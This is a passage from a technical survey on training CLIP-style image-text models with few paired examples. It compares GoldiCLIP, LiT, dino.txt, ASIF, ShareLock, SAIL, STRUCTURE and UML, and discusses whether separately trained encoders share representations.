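| FLAIR's matching loss | 37.7% | 36.2% |
| Captions and regions added | 42.1% | 37.5% |
| Questions added | 42.1% | 37.6% |
| Learned weights added | 42.9% | 38.8% |
| Self-distillation added | 45.1% | 40.1% |

The decoder and self-distillation account for most of GoldiCLIP's retrieval gain. Captioning helps GoldiCLIP even on a very small dataset, whereas MaMMUT needed a large budget to beat CLIP. These findings are compatible because each addition to GoldiCLIP also adds compute, while the MaMMUT comparison holds compute fixed. The detailed captions probably also give the decoder more to learn from than alt-text would.

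The full model does very well at retrieval for the number of images it was trained on but remains far behind at classification. All models in this table use a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

| Model | Images | Right MS-COCO image first | ImageNet | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, small training set | 30 million | 49.0% | 51.0% | 22.0% |
| DreamLIP | 30 million | 44.8% | 58.1% | 22.7% |
| GoldiCLIP | 27 million | 55.5% | 57.4% | 34.5% |
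| CLIP on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 41.7% | 70.2% | 87.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 52.5% | 78.2% | 93.4% |

GoldiCLIP's three-point lead over SigLIP 2 at retrieval depends on recomputing the image embedding for every query. With one fixed embedding per image, as in SigLIP 2, it scores 52.3%, which ties SigLIP 2 despite GoldiCLIP being trained on so few images. On questions that require finding a relevant picture, it scores 55.8%, against 57.0% for SigLIP 2.

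These results depend on more data than the 27 million images, because GoldiCLIP also relies on other models. It uses DreamLIP's captioning models, the detector OWLv2 to find regions, and the language model Phi-3.5-mini to write three to five questions and answers per image from an existing caption. The questions therefore contain no visual information that wasn't already in the caption.

On ImageNet, GoldiCLIP is 20.8 points behind SigLIP 2 and slightly behind DreamLIP, which uses far fewer training signals. On aircraft types, it scores 6.6%, while SigLIP 2 scores 54.8%. *GoldiCLIP* attributes the gap to the narrower range of concepts in its images and to captions that leave out specific names. It acknowledges that richer supervision alone does not close the gap.

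## Connecting image and text models that were trained separately

Photographs without captions and text without pictures are far more plentiful than matching pairs. An image encoder trained only on photographs can produce similar representations for pictures of dogs, and a language model trained only on text produces related representations for "dog" and "puppy". Pairs might then be needed only to learn which pictures go with which words. CLIP instead learns about images, language and the link between them from the same pairs.

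### Freezing the image encoder

Two years before SigLIP, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Google (*LiT*, 2021) took a trained image encoder and froze its weights. They then trained only the text encoder, using CLIP's contrastive loss.

"LiT: Zero-Shot Transfer with Locked-image text Tuning" compared three ways of training on the same 4 billion web pairs. With a frozen, pretrained image encoder, the model reached 70.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Training the same pretrained encoder further on the pairs lowered accuracy to 57.2%, and starting both encoders from random weights gave 50.6%. The frozen version fit its training pairs less well but did better on other data, such as MS-COCO's captions. Adapting the encoder to web captions apparently made its features less general.

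A good image encoder also shortens the training on pairs. With its best image encoder, LiT reached 81.7% after 300 million samples, while OpenAI's CLIP took about 40 times as many to reach 76.2%. But LiT's largest version used more data than CLIP. Its image encoder was first trained on JFT-3B, a private Google set of 3 billion labelled images. The text encoder was then trained on 18 billion samples from the 4 billion pairs, ten times as many pairs as OpenAI had, and the model scored 85.2%. A version built from public data, with 25 million pairs and an encoder trained on labelled images, scored 75.7%.

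Freezing helped much less with retrieval. In long runs, models with an adjustable image encoder sometimes overtook LiT at matching pictures with captions.

*DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni et al., 2024) reports the same problem with LiT applied to DINOv2, Meta's image encoder trained without labels or captions. Plain LiT scored 78.8% on ImageNet, against 73.0% for a CLIP model trained from scratch for the same number of steps. But it ranked the right MS-COCO image first for 30.2% of captions, against CLIP's 38.0%. The paper's method, dino.txt, adds two trainable Transformer blocks after the frozen encoder so that the image features can adapt a little. These blocks raised the retrieval score from 35.1% to 42.1% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. With a larger text encoder and better-balanced data, dino.txt reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 45.4% on retrieval, where SigLIP still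 scored higher at 51.1%.

Training dino.txt took 19 hours on 128 GPUs, while a CLIP model trained from scratch on the same data took 110 hours to reach 79.0%. The method saves much compute, but it draws its pairs from a pool of 2.3 billion and processes 3.2 billion samples, so it isn't evidence that a few pairs are enough. According to *dinov3.seg* (2026), the same kind of text alignment is available for DINOv3, the next version of the encoder.

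### Linking two encoders without training

Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022), in *ASIF*, froze both encoders and trained nothing at all. ASIF stores a collection of pairs and describes every new image by its similarity to each stored image. It describes every new text by its similarity to each stored caption. If $v$ is the new image's embedding and $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are those of the stored images, the description is

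$$r(v) = [\cos(v,v_1),\ \cos(v,v_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(v,v_n)].$$

The two encoders may produce vectors of different lengths with unrelated meanings, but ASIF can compare the two descriptions directly because both have $n$ numbers, and the $i$-th number in each corresponds to the same stored pair.

Suppose the collection has just three captioned photographs, of a beach, a dog and a bus. A new photograph shows a puppy on some sand, and the two possible labels are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bus". The encoders might give these similarities:

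| Stored pair | New photograph | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

ASIF keeps only the highest few numbers in each column and raises them to a power, which gives the closest matches more weight. Keeping two and squaring them turns the photograph's column into (0.25, 0.64, 0), the dog label's into (0, 0.49, 0.09) and the bus label's into (0, 0.09, 0.64). The cosine similarity between the photograph and the dog label is then

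$$\frac{0.64\times 0.49}{\sqrt{0.25^2+0.64^2}\,\sqrt{0.49^2+0.09^2}} \approx 0.92.$$

For the bus label it is about 0.13, so ASIF chooses the dog.

The real system stored 1.6 million pairs from CC12M, kept the 800 highest similarities and raised them to the eighth power. It scored 60.9% on ImageNet with an image encoder trained on ImageNet's labels and 53.0% with a smaller one trained without labels. With 10,000 pairs, it reached 18%.

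Norelli and colleagues compare these scores with 70.1% for LiT and 50.6% for training from scratch. They list 901 million pairs for those two runs, but Zhai and colleagues give 4 billion. The smaller figure may be the number of samples seen. If so, the training from scratch was short by CLIP's standards, and 50.6% is a weak baseline.

The stored pairs are ASIF's only link between pictures and words, so changing them changes the model immediately. ASIF at first classified 29.4% of satellite images correctly, and adding 100 labelled satellite images to the collection raised this to 82.2%. The encoder could evidently already tell the kinds of terrain apart, but the collection had too few examples to connect them with their names. However, ASIF takes more memory and computation than CLIP because it has to compare every new image with the whole collection.

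### Training a small layer between frozen encoders

In LiT, a pretrained text encoder helped only slightly, and freezing it worked badly. Stronger language models have since made pretrained text encoders more useful, even when frozen. Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues froze both DINOv2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024). Their method, ShareLock, trains only a four-layer network that maps Llama's text features into DINOv2's image space. They also ran LiT and ASIF on the same image features.

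| Pairs | ShareLock | LiT | ASIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83,000 | 36.9% | 21.4% | 9.4% |
| 563,000 | 51.5% | 44.5% | 21.6% |
| 2.8 million | 54.5% | 46.8% | – |
| 8.5 million | 62.0% | 59.9% | – |

A CLIP model with a smaller image encoder, trained from scratch on the 2.8 million pairs, scored 16.0%. ShareLock's lead over LiT shrinks from 15.5 points to 2.1 as the number of pairs grows, because LiT's text encoder can learn more from them. Frozen language models therefore help most when pairs are very scarce.

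The language model also contributes knowledge that the pairs lack. ShareLock trained on English captions, yet it scored 38.7% on ImageNet with the class names in Chinese, where OpenAI's CLIP scored 1.4%. Llama had learned Chinese from text, and the mapping learned from English captions also worked for Chinese. Specific product names transferred much less well. On car models, ShareLock scored 15.0% with 8.5 million pairs, compared with 64.7% for OpenAI's CLIP.

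In *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024) connected the image model DINOv2 to NV-Embed-2, a language model tuned to produce text embeddings, by training small layers on both sides. Their method, SAIL, used 23 million images from CC3M, CC12M and YFCC-15M, each with its web caption and a long model-written one. SAIL scored 73.4% on ImageNet, slightly above the 72.7% of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and was also better at retrieval. It was far worse at identifying car models, scoring 44.6% against the CLIP model's 89.6%.

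The choice of language model mattered more than the number of pairs. SAIL still scored 72.1% when trained with 7.7 million images instead of 23 million. Replacing NV-Embed-2 with a smaller language model cut the score to 65.4%, even with all 23 million images. Training took about five hours on one GPU, not counting the time to compute the features, because the frozen encoders process each image and text once and training reuses the stored features.

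### Eighty thousand pairs

Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You*, aimed at fields such as medicine and biology, where even a million pairs may be out of reach. With so few examples, a learned mapping can fit the training pairs while scrambling everything in between. Their method, STRUCTURE, adds a penalty for this:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\left[D(P_{\text{image}}, P'_{\text{image}}) + D(P_{\text{text}}, P'_{\text{text}})\right].$$

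Each table $P$ gives the similarity of every sample to every other in the frozen encoder's space, converted into probabilities with a softmax. $P'$ gives the corresponding probabilities after the mapping. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If the image encoder puts a beagle close to other dogs, a mapping that moves it next to a bus increases the loss.

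Gröger and colleagues also choose which layer of each encoder to connect. They use the pair of layers in which samples have the most similar sets of neighbours, rather than always using the last layers. With 80,000 MS-COCO pairs, a plain linear mapping scored 9.9% on ImageNet. Choosing better layers raised this to 10.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 24.7%. The best variant reached 26.8%.

ShareLock did better with nearly the same photographs and no such penalty. Its language model was much stronger than the RoBERTa model used here, but it also maps only the text and leaves the image space unchanged. When Ruthardt and colleagues trained mappings for both images and text, ShareLock's accuracy on 2.8 million pairs fell from 54.5% to 43.7%. Part of STRUCTURE's gain may therefore come from reducing harm that mapping only the text would avoid.

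STRUCTURE matches CLIP on ImageNet only after also training on 17 labelled ImageNet images per class, or 17,000 in total. This is useful for someone who can label a few images per class, but it is no longer zero-shot classification.

| Method | Pairs | Frozen encoders | What is trained on the pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiT, largest | 4 billion | ViT-g/14 | Text encoder | 85.2% |
| dino.txt | 2.3 billion (pool) | DINOv2 | Text encoder, two image blocks | 81.4% |
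| LiT, public data | 25 million | ViT-L/16 | Text encoder | 75.7% |
| SAIL | 23 million | DINOv2, NV-Embed-2 | Small layers on both sides | 73.4% |
| ShareLock | 8.5 million | DINOv2, Llama-3 | Small network on the text side | 62.0% |
| ASIF | 1.6 million | DeiT, SentenceT | Nothing | 60.9% |
| ASIF | 1.6 million | DINO, SentenceT | Nothing | 53.0% |
| ShareLock | 83,000 | DINOv2, Llama-3 | Small network on the text side | 36.9% |
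| STRUCTURE | 80,000 | DINOv2, RoBERTa | Linear mappings on both sides | 26.8% |

### Do separate models arrange concepts in the same way?

A small mapping can work only if the two encoders already represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that we should expect this similarity because, as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from.

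One common test of how similarly an image encoder and a language model measure distance uses a set of picture-caption pairs. For each pair, researchers list the $k$ other pairs whose pictures the image encoder puts closest to its picture, and the $k$ whose captions the language model puts closest to its caption. If $k$ is 10 and three pairs appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that image and language models measure distance more similarly as they get larger.

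Later work disputes the extent of this agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that measured agreement drops sharply on larger test sets, and that the gain from stronger language models levels off. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop comes at least partly from how agreement is measured. The measure uses a picture's ten nearest neighbours, which are the closest 1% of 1,000 pictures but the closest 0.001% of a million. Two models can both place a picture among those of dogs on beaches and still differ on which ten of several thousand such pictures are nearest to it.

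Each caption mentions only some of what a picture shows, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that testing with a single caption per picture lowers the measured agreement between image and text models. Language models also differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, so a low score can reflect sensitivity to wording rather than a difference in how the model represents the world. Correcting for this sensitivity changes which models rank highest.

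Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that newer and more capable language models continue to align better with image models, provided the captions are clean and informative. But the alignment remains well below that between two image models or two language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how models use their representations to produce words. At a given layer, each word has a vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. Rotating a language model's whole set of vectors roughly lines it up with a vision model's set, but the rotation has to be fitted on some known words.

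Direct tests of alignment are more relevant to CLIP than the neighbour scores. Ruthardt and colleagues trained a mapping on some classes of animals, aircraft and objects, then tested it on classes absent from that training. The test was zero-shot for the mapping in the older, stricter sense, though the image encoder, DINOv2, may have been trained on pictures of the test classes. Average accuracy was 42.8% with class names encoded by Gemma-2, a language model trained only on text, and 4.5% when arbitrary codes replaced the names. The similarities between things as represented in the language model must therefore match those in the image encoder to a considerable degree.

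Not every encoder fits this well. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear layers between various frozen encoders using 2.2 million pairs, then tested retrieval on MS-COCO. Encoders that group pictures of the same thing tightly did best, and the correlation between retrieval performance and a test of such grouping was 0.991. Encoders trained to fill in missing pixels did much worse, and one with a billion parameters scored below a DINOv2 model with 86 million. The evidence supports a partial similarity between image and text representations, which depends on how a model was trained and is enough to reduce the number of pairs needed. It doesn't show that all large models are approaching the same representation, or that pairs will become unnecessary.

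### Learning from text that has no matching images

*Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text can improve an image model without image-text pairs. Its method, UML, passes images and text in turn through a network that uses the same weights for both, so the text can change how the network handles images.

Their theory assumes that both kinds of data depend on some shared hidden factors. In a linear version of this model, the information that each kind provides about those factors simply adds up:

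$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{images}} + I_{\text{text}}.$$

Text can then narrow down something that images leave uncertain. But the theory also assumes that researchers know how each sample depends on the shared factors. For real photographs and sentences, a model would normally learn much of that from pairs.

In the main experiments, the image encoder was a small DINOv2 model and the text came from OpenLLaMA, a frozen language model. With one labelled image per class, adding text raised average accuracy on nine datasets from 45.5% to 51.4%. With full training on all the labelled images, adding text raised it from 81.5% to 84.0%. Adding text on unrelated subjects did not improve accuracy.

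Gupta and colleagues also estimated how many words are worth one image to an image classifier. On a test of pet breeds, an extra image helped as much as about 1,034 words when the encoders had been trained separately, and about 228 words with CLIP's encoders. Text is therefore more useful to the classifier when the encoders have already been trained together on image-text pairs.

These results don't show that CLIP can do without paired data. In the main experiments, the texts described the classes in each dataset and were labelled by class, so the labels linked images to text even though no image had its own caption. In other experiments, which didn't use such labels during the shared training, the gains were usually smaller, and a classifier still had to be trained on labelled images afterwards. The method discards the text side after training, and none of these experiments tested whether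 the model could classify images from class names alone.

### The data behind the frozen encoders

The number of pairs leaves out whatever the frozen encoders learned beforehand.

| Method | Data behind the image encoder | Data behind the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LiT, largest | 3 billion labelled images | None besides the pairs |
| LiT, public data | ImageNet's larger labelled collection | Not part of the frozen encoder |
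| ASIF with DeiT | ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images | More than 1 billion sentences |
| ASIF with DINO | ImageNet's images, without labels | More than 1 billion sentences |
| dino.txt | DINOv2's unlabelled images | None besides the pairs |
| ShareLock, SAIL, STRUCTURE | DINOv2's unlabelled images | A language model's training text |

When interpreting the scores, it matters most whether the image encoder was trained with ImageNet's labels. Zhai and colleagues applied LiT to several image encoders of the same size, using the same 15 million pairs. Two encoders trained on ImageNet's images without labels scored 55.4% and 55.5% on ImageNet. One trained on the same images with labels scored 64.3%, but it was worse at finding MS-COCO captions, scoring 25.4% compared with about 33.5% for the other two. It had already learned the test's 1,000 classes from the labels, so the text encoder only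 had to match names to them.

ASIF's 60.9% has the same problem, so the 53.0% from its encoder trained without labels better indicates what 1.6 million pairs can achieve. ASIF's two settings were also tuned on ImageNet images. The public version of LiT used labels from the collection that ImageNet was drawn from, so its 75.7% doesn't show that 25 million pairs alone are enough to learn those classes. For LiT's largest version, Google removed near-copies of ImageNet's training and test images from both the labelled images and the pairs. In a separate test with a smaller encoder, removing such copies from the pairs lowered accuracy only from 70.2% to 69.9%.

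ShareLock, SAIL, dino.txt and STRUCTURE avoid this advantage because they use DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Their scores could still benefit if the encoder was trained on ImageNet images or similar ones. SAIL also brings in paired data through its long captions, which were generated by ShareGPT4V, DreamLIP's main captioner.

Even after this accounting, connecting separately trained models reduces the number of pairs needed. Unlabelled photographs and ordinary text are much easier to collect than good captions, and one encoder can be reused in many projects. The saving is largest for common objects in ordinary photographs, where strong encoders already exist. With 80,000 pairs, STRUCTURE was only about 15% accurate at classifying pet breeds, although a classifier using DINOv2's features can separate those breeds well with a few labelled examples of each. For such subjects, the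 names are missing, and someone still has to supply images paired with them.
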